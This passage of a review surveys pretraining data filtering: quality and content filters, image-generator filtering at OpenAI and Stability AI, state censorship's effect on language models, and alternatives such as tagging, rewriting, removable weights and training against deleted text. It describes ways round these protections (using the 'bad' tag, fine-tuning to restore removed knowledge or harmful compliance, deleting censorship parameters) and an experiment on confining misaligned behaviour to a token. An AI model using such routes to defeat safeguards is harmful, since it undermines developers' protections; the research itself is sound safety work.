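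Ma and colleagues conclude that quality filters tend to exclude code, but their counts are mixed. The DCLM classifier kept 1,544 pages related to code, more than a random selection of the same size (1,003) but fewer than the diversity method (1,879). Of three other quality filters, one kept 1,378 and the other two kept only 837 and 712. A developer therefore has to check what a particular filter removes. *CuraWeb*, for example, reports that its quality classifier removed games, online communities and reference pages at above-average rates but removed few pages about religion or clothing.

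### How strict a filter should be

If larger models benefit more from varied text, developers should loosen their filters as computing power grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 models on web pages chosen for their similarity to test questions. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% to 30% as training compute grew from 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations. At the sizes they tested, a model trained on unfiltered text still needed 4.7 times as much computing power to match the scores of one trained on selected text.

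The evidence for this trend is not settled. Their scaling laws were based on models trained with at most 10²² operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* ran a similar experiment with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend after accounting for noise. The paper suggests that extrapolation explains the disagreement.

Repeating good text may also work better than adding worse text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline could beat one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, with the same total number of training tokens. They had to adjust weight decay, a setting that limits the harm from repetition by keeping a model's weights small.

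This result is compatible with the case for dropping filters, because a single pass gives a model little chance to learn from messy text. Mohri and colleagues found that the unfiltered crawl could need around ten passes to outperform filtered text. Filtered text is therefore the better choice for a developer with enough computing power for only one pass over the larger collection. The case for loosening the filter is stronger when the developer has already repeated the best text many times and still has computing power to spare.

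### Quality and content filters compared

Developers use quality filters to get a more capable model from a given amount of training, and content filters to make a model safer. Content filters rarely improve a model's general ability. When Longpre and colleagues compared the two kinds, quality filters raised average scores on question answering, while most toxicity filters lowered them.

A strict quality filter can remove most of a corpus, including much of the fiction or code. A narrow content filter may delete only 1% of pages, but its mistakes are concentrated in subjects, such as sexual health, that share words with the material it targets.

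More computing power seems to weaken the case for quality filters, while Rathi and Radford found that content filters suppress their target more strongly in larger models. Both trends could occur because larger models can learn more from the pages that a filter deletes, so deleting them makes a bigger difference. The model loses useful knowledge if those pages are repair manuals, but a filter that deletes instructions for growing a pathogen is meant to have this effect.

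Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text eventually gives a lower loss than filtered text, but they tested quality filters, so the result doesn't settle whether developers should keep harmful content. They did not test what their models knew about weapons, how often the models produced abuse, or how well they learned to refuse harmful requests. A lower loss could even be a bad sign if part of the improvement came from dangerous text.

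Their experiments with junk also suggest a problem for content filters. If a large model can learn from pages whose words are in random order, it may also learn about pathogens from the few garbled or badly written pages that a filter misses.

If developers dropped quality filters, they would also have to run content filters over far more text and rely on them to remove adult pages that the quality filters would have removed. FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed almost all adult pages from one corpus, though it wasn't designed to, and *CuraWeb*'s classifier also removed them at an above-average rate.

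## Evidence from released systems and censored corpora

Most experiments on filtering use models too small to be commercial products. Released systems show what happens at full scale, with the filters developers use in practice and customers who complain about missing content. Governments have also censored large bodies of text for decades, which no laboratory could reproduce. But causes are harder to separate in this evidence than in experiments. A developer that changes its filter often changes the model's design, the amount of data and the post-training in the same release, and any of these can alter the output. Likewise, a censored encyclopedia differs from an uncensored one in its size and authors as well as in what the censors removed.

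### Women in DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI trained its image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. In a 2022 account of that data, OpenAI describes using classifiers to remove pictures of graphic violence and sexual content. It set strict thresholds because a model can be taught more later, but removing what it has already learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the pictures, and most of those removed didn't break the company's content rules.

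To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered pictures and the other on the unfiltered ones. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended, but was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests two causes: the data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may themselves be biased.

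The filters looked only at the images, so OpenAI separately measured what they removed by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. That seems too small a change to produce an almost all-male set of chief executives, unless the filters removed far more images of women in some categories than in others or the model exaggerated a slight imbalance. OpenAI gives no counts for the "ceo" prompt, so the size of the effect is unclear. Its direction matches the audits of text, in which filtering with a list of sexual words removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

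OpenAI then corrected the balance without putting any pictures back. Its account explains the idea with an imaginary dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, cats make up two-thirds of what remains. Counting each surviving dog twice during training restores the original balance. For real pictures, which don't come sorted into categories, the company trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture x is then:

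weight of x = P(unfiltered, given x) ÷ P(filtered, given x)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 4. The weight equals the overall retention rate divided by the rate for similar pictures, so it undoes the filter's change to each kind of picture's share of the dataset. In the imaginary dataset, the overall rate is 37.5%, which gives dogs a weight of 1.5 and cats a weight of 0.75.

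OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier. Every remaining picture had passed the filter, so a classifier that reproduced the filter exactly would weight them all equally and correct nothing. A weaker classifier recognises only broad kinds of picture that the filter tends to remove.

After more training with these weights, the filtered copy behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the bias. The changes in the frequency of the two words shrank from 14% and 6% to about 1% in either direction. A developer could reweight text the same way, for example by giving more weight to the sexual-health pages that remain after a blocklist is applied. This can't help if no pages on a topic remain. It would also work badly if the remaining pages are unusual, since giving more weight to euphemistic pages doesn't restore the plain language that was removed.

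OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for categories such as hateful imagery. It says this enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female. GPT-4 was also rewriting users' prompts before the image model received them, so this result doesn't show that the looser filters overcorrected.

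### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI had a more public failure in November 2022, when it released version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion. It had removed adult pictures from the training data using a classifier that scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1. If the scores are read as probabilities, the filter removed even pictures rated almost 90% likely to be harmless.

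The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that a model able to draw both children and pornography was too dangerous, so the company had to block one or the other (Fortune, 2022). Some users called this censorship. Others complained about ordinary pictures of people. Weights & Biases, a developer-tools company, said these were worse overall because the training data contained fewer humans.

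Stability AI agreed within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the new dataset greatly improved the model's pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter to reduce false alarms. PromptLayer, a software vendor, lists the new threshold as 0.98, at which the filter removes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly explicit. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, but its announcement gave no measurements.

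Stable Diffusion 2.1 comes closer to a controlled test than most releases. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Version 2* release notes, it has the same size and architecture as 2.0, and the company made it by training 2.0 further on the less strictly filtered images. But in the announcement, the company also credits more data and training, either of which could improve how well the model draws hands.

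Comparing 2.0 with the original Stable Diffusion is much less informative. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, along with the filtered data. Users soon found that prompts asking for a particular artist's style no longer worked, and some concluded that Stability AI had deleted those artists' pictures. The Decoder reported that it had not, and Mostaque attributed the change to how the tool encodes its data. It is easy to blame the wrong cause for a real loss in any released system.

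After these problems, OpenAI and Stability AI both kept filtering but made their filters less strict. Their experience is good evidence that an aggressive filter can cause collateral loss, but not that every content filter must.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

The image filters targeted sex and violence. Researchers have studied the effects of removing a viewpoint by using text that a government had already censored. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia about 16 times larger. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and allows only government media as sources for sensitive pages. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page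 on the June Fourth Movement, they got an error message.

They used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts point in similar directions. For each political word t, they calculated:

s(t) = average similarity of t to positive words − average similarity of t to negative words

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors. The effect size is the difference between the two encyclopedias' average s for a category, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. One set of comparison words came from Chinese government propaganda, which associates the party with stability and prosperity, and democracy with chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of praise and criticism. Positive figures in the table mean that Baidu Baike was more favourable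 than Wikipedia.

| Category | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | +1.05 | +1.39 |
| People the party praises | +0.59 | +1.17 |
| Social control | +0.70 | +0.68 |
| Surveillance | +0.09 | +0.73 |
| Historical events | +0.14 | +0.27 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | +0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
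| People the party denounces | −0.91 | +0.50 |

Most of the results go in the direction the government would want, and several are large. The exception is the last row, where dissidents score worse on one measure and better on the other. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to acquire a clear association. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people they checked than Baidu Baike did. Deleting text about a subject may therefore leave a model without clear associations for it, while rewriting the text gives the model the associations the censor wants.

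Yang and Roberts also tested whether these differences affect a practical task. They trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative on the same labelled examples, changing only the embeddings. The best program was about as accurate with Baidu Baike's embeddings (82.8%) as with Wikipedia's (81.6%), but the errors differed. With Baidu Baike's, the programs rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. For example, one program using Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled a headline about Taiwan's president wishing Hong Kong democracy as negative, although human readers considered it positive. But the same program did worse with Wikipedia's embeddings on a critical headline about cancel culture, which it labelled as positive.

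For freedom, the gap in the best program was less than a third of the gap in the simplest one, so a better model may depend less on these associations. Yang and Roberts also say they can't isolate how much of the gap comes from censorship, because censorship affects who becomes an editor and what editors choose to write, as well as what reviewers reject. Baidu Baike's rule on sources also adds official text, which a filter that only deletes would not do.

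### Training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) had more control over the training data. They continued pretraining separate copies of two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. The six collections were about the same size, and the researchers had removed likely hate speech, so any effect would come from ordinary political writing.

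The political compass test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements, gave each model a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 after training on Reddit text and by 0.64 after training on news. Repeating the partisan text more often, or adding more of it, didn't push the model to either extreme.

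The test itself is questionable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on Western debates and that critics have accused it of unclear scoring and a libertarian bias. Their practical tests are more useful. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall scores stayed within about three points of the original model's, but each side had its own blind spots:

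- Hate speech: the versions trained on left-leaning text were generally better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text tended to be better at detecting hatred of white people and men. The score for hatred of Black people was 89.9 with left-leaning news and 88.0 with right-leaning Reddit posts. For hatred of white people, it was 85.1 with left-leaning Reddit posts and 86.9 with right-leaning ones.
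- Misinformation: each side was stricter with the other side's media than with its own. In one pair of examples, the left-trained versions accepted a false statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices, and the right-trained versions accepted one by Donald Trump about crime.

These results support the critics' claim that training data affects what a model recognises, whichever side's text a filter removes, although the differences are mostly a point or two. Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single version, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the range of perspectives. But combining models usually helps even when their perspectives don't differ, so a fairer comparison would have been with a group of models that all lean the same way.

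Feng and colleagues warn that filtering out political bias risks censorship and exclusion, but they didn't test a filter. They did their partisan training on models already pretrained on a broad mix of text. A model pretrained without one side's arguments might behave quite differently.

### State media in other countries' models

Censored text can also affect models whose developers do not intend to censor anything. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

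To test the effect of scripted news articles, researchers continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had less effect, and random Chinese web pages had even less. The original model said in Chinese that China was an autocracy. After training on all 64,000 scripted articles, it denied this and called China a democracy, while the version trained on random web pages still called it an autocracy.

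Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. A wider test covered 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in its language rather than in English.

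The comparison between languages is weaker evidence than the training experiment. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, and training Llama 2 on random Chinese pages also made it somewhat more favourable to China. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies could have other explanations and base their conclusion on the studies taken together. Fortune (2026) notes that the findings don't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

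Filtering could reduce this influence, but not easily. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copies. A filter that recognised the scripts wherever they appeared would remove one side of many disputes, so it would also filter by viewpoint, even if its makers objected only to the government's methods. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of safety techniques, points out that censors can use the same tools. A government that filters public text can influence foreign models without their developers' knowledge.

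### China's rules for training data

China also regulates its own developers directly, mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise these rules in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Companies must ensure that their training data is lawful, and must prevent illegal content by screening and by retraining their models. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. According to the internet regulator, 238 services completed this registration in 2024.

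A company can meet these requirements by filtering its corpus, training the model to refuse, or blocking answers as they appear. According to the regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for web crawling, while other companies improved the software that blocks political and pornographic content. This is direct evidence that regulation has affected training data, but the quoted passage doesn't name the sources Baichuan dropped.

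### Missing knowledge or trained refusal

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. All the models except DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2023.

If censored training data caused the Chinese models' refusals, those models should refuse much less often in English, because English text about China is mostly uncensored. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Chinese and foreign models behaved more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just weaker or more cautious in general. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't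 explain the whole difference, though it may explain part of it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that predates the 2023 rules, refused least. They consider this suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

A later test controls better for general caution. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs 32 questions about China with similar questions about other countries. One pair, for example, matches Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. In 29 of the pairs, at least one Chinese model censored only the question about China. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions neutrally. Censorship by a single model is a weak criterion because the researchers tested many, but a general reluctance to discuss state violence would hardly explain the pattern.

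Western models also withhold political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or selective omissions across the models, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

Several studies of DeepSeek help to show where its censorship comes from, and most of them point to stages after pretraining:

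- The service: *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent DeepSeek-R1 questions on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service. Some came back with only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which shows nothing about what the model knows.
- Later training: *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the prompts for R1's refusals and not for V3's, but V3 was at least willing to respond to most of the same questions.
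- Transfer: *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it, meaning models that learn from its answers. Later training is therefore enough to install the behaviour.
- Removal: *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes developers who deleted the parameters most associated with censorship in R1. They reported that the model then answered sensitive questions and kept most of its general ability.

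The last of these is the most informative about pretraining. Deleting parameters doesn't add facts to a model, so if the edited model's answers were accurate, R1 must have learned the censored material and then learned not to discuss it.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret than refusals. The Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study gave completely inaccurate answers 8–22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A model might invent this because its training data barely mentions Liu, or because post-training taught it to avoid the true answer.

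Base models can help tell these explanations apart because they have had no post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adjusted a base version of Alibaba's Qwen until its activations matched those of the finished model on harmless text. The two still differed sharply on sensitive questions about China, while a pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. This suggests that Qwen's sensitivity to these topics came from post-training. But when the researchers applied their method to a DeepSeek base model, the same questions ranked in the top 5% of groups, so pretraining data may matter there. A simpler check would be to have Chinese and foreign base models complete plain factual sentences about Liu or the 1989 protests. If the Chinese models got these facts wrong much more often than other facts of similar obscurity, the most likely cause would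 be text missing from their pretraining data.

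## Tests of methods that keep the text

Many of the side effects described so far come from deleting whole documents. A developer can instead keep a harmful document and change what the model learns from it. Such a method could replace deletion only if it preserved the knowledge that deletion removes and still gave similar protection.

### Labelling good and bad sentences

The simplest approach is to label the text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data, then put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, with different probabilities for what follows each tag. When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with the good tag. On the clinic's page, the sentences about antibiotics would get the good tag and a reader's question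 full of swearing would get the bad one, but the model would still learn the slang in the question.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They compared tagging with filtering, which deleted the lowest-scoring documents and repeated the rest so that every model trained for equally long. Tagging lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a 0-to-1 scale. Filtering produced the second-lowest toxicity. The tagged model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse.

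Filtering did better on computer code by two measures. It produced the fewest violations of Python's style rules, and it was the only method that matched ordinary training at solving programming problems within 100 attempts. By a third measure, how closely a model's predictions match those of a much larger model, filtering damaged coding ability the most.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, labeled training text in plain English. They cut documents into 2,000-token pieces and scored each piece for toxicity with Perspective. They began most of the clearly harmless pieces with an instruction such as "This is a non-toxic post", and most of the toxic ones with the opposite. Pieces with middling scores got no label. For comparison, they also trained models on filtered data, in which harmless pieces replaced the toxic 4%.

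When a prompt began with the harmless label, the labelled models were 61% less likely than ordinary ones to write something toxic in 25 attempts. Filtering reduced that likelihood by 17%. Without the label in the prompt, the labelled models' reduction was only about 7%. Labelling therefore works mainly when the prompt includes the harmless label, while filtering lowers toxicity whatever the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that a user can also put the toxic label first to get more toxic text. This is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download.

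Labelling had no clear advantage over filtering in recognising abuse either. On four tests of detecting offensive text, models trained on labelled text scored 1.3% higher than ordinary models, and models trained on filtered text scored 2.5% higher. In a separate run with a small model, the researchers deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, and detection fell by 8%. That run removed only 2.5% of documents, so the filtering method may matter as much as the amount removed.

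### Confining misbehaviour to a special token

The team that had tried adding aligned stories (Tice and colleagues) later tested a more elaborate label. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token that marks a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in this mode. In an invented example, an AI in quarantine tells a patient with chlamydia to skip the antibiotics, and a researcher's note explains that it would recommend treatment in any other setting.

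Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a prompt saying that the model was in quarantine. They hoped the model would associate the bad advice with the token and behave normally when the token was absent. Without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had skipped the special documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rate fell from 41% to 17%.

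The token did not fully confine the behavior. When the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" without using the special token, the rate of risky advice rose to 51%. The method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. A simpler method, in which the prompt tells the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice and the developer later drops that prompt, worked at least as well. The experiment used bad examples in post-training, so it doesn't show whether a token could confine what a model learns from abusive web pages.

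### Rewriting harmful pages

Labels leave the harmful wording in place. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, instead rewrote harmful pages and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the result. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them in three ways:

- Pages scoring 1 to 3: an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites them with context and warnings.
- Pages scoring 4 or 5: a model turns them into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons.
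- Unsafe text that remains: a special tag appears at random points in it. As the finished model writes, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

Suppose a forum post says that garlic cures chlamydia and mocks people who take antibiotics. The rewritten version might be a classroom discussion of why people believe this claim and why it is dangerous. A model trained on the rewritten version would learn about the myth, but probably not the insults.

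Rewriting can also lose facts. In one of the paper's examples, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, was rewritten as a conversation between a parent and a child. The printed excerpt explains that lynchings were racist violence, but leaves out Duluth, the year and the number of victims.

The researchers gave each model safety training and fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens that training. They then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

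| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding the tags and the search procedure lowered the rate to about 8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that "Safety is not about censorship" and that a model needs careful exposure to harmful subjects.

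The table supports a narrower conclusion. Rewriting accounts for about 10 points of the improvement over training on only the safest pages, and adding refusals and moral lessons accounts for nearly 14. Rewriting alone gained only 5 points over unfiltered text. A developer who deletes harmful pages could still add refusals and moral lessons, so a fairer test would add them to the filtered corpus too.

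Chance may explain some of these differences. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated full pretraining runs on the same data and gave every model the same safety training. Which attacks worked depended far more on the run than on the data. This result is about which attacks succeed, not how many, but it is still a reason to distrust small differences between single models.

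*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives better evidence about lost knowledge. It trained models on safe pages and varied when it added the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model that had this added material from the start scored 12.7%, and one that never had it scored 6.0%. This test accounts for most of the gap between their averages on seven tests (37.2% and 36.1%). But a model that got the material only after 60% of training scored 5.8% on TriviaQA, no better than the model that never had it.

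This suggests that the model lost facts through deletion and that rewriting kept some of them. But the rewritten text is also cleaner and more educational than ordinary web pages, which may explain part of the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers could add the same amount of educational text, made from safe pages, to the safe-only model's training data. They would also need a model trained on the original harmful pages, which this comparison lacks.

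### Later tests of the rewritten data

*Deep Ignorance* tested the Safety Pretraining models and found that they were not consistently more robust than unfiltered ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the released model, SafeLM. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, SafeLM and an ordinary model each complied with over 75% of harmful requests. SafeLM's rate was still above 60% when it used its special search procedure.

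To find out why, the same researchers built a small artificial world of invented drugs with good and bad effects. A statement that drug B causes heart failure counts as acceptable, because a patient might need to know it. Text that starts from heart failure and names a drug that causes it counts as harmful. Models trained without the harmful kind could still infer it from the acceptable kind. After harmless fine-tuning, they answered 43% of harmful requests. Models trained on the harmful text rewritten as warnings answered 62%, presumably because a warning still links the drug to the effect.

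Deleting every mention of a bad effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. This broad filter removed useful knowledge while the narrow one didn't protect, which is the tradeoff critics describe. The models had only 135 million parameters and knew little beyond this invented pharmacology, so the percentages are weak evidence about real systems.

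*Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding a safety verdict after about every hundred words of training text, so that the model learns to check what it has just written. In the artificial world, this reduced harmful answers to 2% after fine-tuning and kept accuracy on harmless questions at 75%. With real text and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the verdicts held harmful compliance to 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples when the developer controlled the fine-tuning and the prompt format. Without that control, harmful compliance rose to 79.5%.

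### Removable parts of the network

Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), trains a model on the unwanted text but confines what it learns from that text to one part of the network. Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. The training program adjusts each weight using a signal called a gradient, and the method blocks some of these gradients when the model trains on flagged documents. After training, the developer can delete the reserved weights.

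Shilov and colleagues changed how the blocking works. The original method interrupts signals as they pass back through the network, which also disturbs the weights beyond that point. Their method calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets those for the ordinary weights to zero. On harmless documents, it switches off the reserved weights during training so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

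If the subject were medicine, training on the clinic's page would adjust only the reserved weights. The developer could give hospitals the full model and release a version without those weights. This method outperformed two filters in the Wikipedia experiment. Its drawback is that the developer has to choose the subject before training begins and spend compute training weights that the released model doesn't use.

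### Training against the deleted text

*DETER*, from November 2026, combines deletion with periodic training during pretraining that makes the words in some of the deleted medical documents less probable to the model. If the clinic's page were among those documents, the model would learn to predict the page's explanation of chlamydia badly. This is meant to make it harder for someone who later has the weights to teach the model the subject.

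The billion-parameter model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a filtered model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The absolute amounts were small, though. It needed 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining data, instead of 0.1 million. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed three times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model. On medical questions, the advantage over token-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

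DETER doesn't preserve breadth. At one billion parameters, the DETER model lost somewhat more knowledge of biology than the model with document filtering alone. The method supplements deletion for developers who are sure they want a subject gone.

### Wrong labels and computing costs

All of these methods depend on a classifier, but the consequences of its mistakes differ depending on the method. The table shows what would happen if the classifier wrongly flagged the clinic's page, and how a user could get around the protection.

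| Method | Effect on the clinic's page | Way around the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model never reads it | Supply the missing text, or fine-tune on it |
| Good and bad tags | The model learns it but avoids writing like it | Use the bad tag |
| Rewriting | The model reads a version that may lack details | Fine-tune, or ask for facts that survived |
| Removable part | Its contents disappear with that part | Fine-tune on the subject |
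| Negative examples | The model trains against it | Fine-tune for longer |

Tagging tolerates labelling mistakes better than the other methods, and its labels can be crude. Prabhumoye and colleagues reduced toxic output by 36% when they labelled text with one of two values, but by only 7% when they used exact toxicity scores. Rathi and Radford found that token-level deletion can also tolerate noisy labels, given enough pretraining compute.

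One proposal for catching what a classifier misses is to filter repeatedly. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, suggests training a model on filtered text, using that model to filter the text again, and so on. For example, the first model might keep a page of coded insults and the second might delete it. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, the share left after n rounds is:

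(1 − p)ⁿ

If each round removes 80% of the remaining cases, two rounds leave 4%. Young expects later rounds to remove a smaller share because the remaining cases are harder, but ran no experiments. Each model may also judge less accurately than the one before. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on heavily filtered text were worse at recognising abuse.

Young also argues that the share of useful documents lost can't exceed:

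(share of harmful documents removed) × (documents both useful and harmful) ÷ (all useful documents)

This limit does not count false alarms. In the earlier invented corpus, suppose every harmless page is useful and no abusive page is. The formula then gives a maximum loss of zero, but the filter deleted 20,900 of the 980,000 harmless pages, or about 2%. Each repeat of the filter could delete more. A gentler version of the proposal would keep some borderline pages by lowering their weight in training instead of deleting them.

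Rewriting takes the most extra computation. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing Maini and colleagues' 100 billion rewritten tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. By the same rule, the classifier that produced the verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* adds about an eighth. These shares shrink as the trained model gets larger if the rewriter and classifier stay the same size. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post proposing that language models score and revise training data, estimates that this would cost 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3.

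### Where deletion still does better

Deletion is most clearly better when the aim is to keep out precise knowledge and anyone can download the model. A tag leaves that knowledge in the weights, and a rewritten page may still state the dangerous fact. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. None of the labelling or rewriting experiments shows comparable resistance. A removable part of the model could be an alternative, because the developer can delete it before release.

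*DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* measured different things, so the 100,000 tokens a filtered model needed to catch up in *DETER* are not directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers, as in *DETER*, by learning their style and vocabulary, while the questions in *Deep Ignorance* require particular facts. How many extra tokens an attacker needs to train a filtered model therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants it to do.

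Deletion also suits text that no user needs, such as private addresses, because a model can't memorise an address that developers have removed from every document. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging made models much less likely to print personal details. But another model that searched for prompts to draw these details out was still finding better ones after ten rounds.
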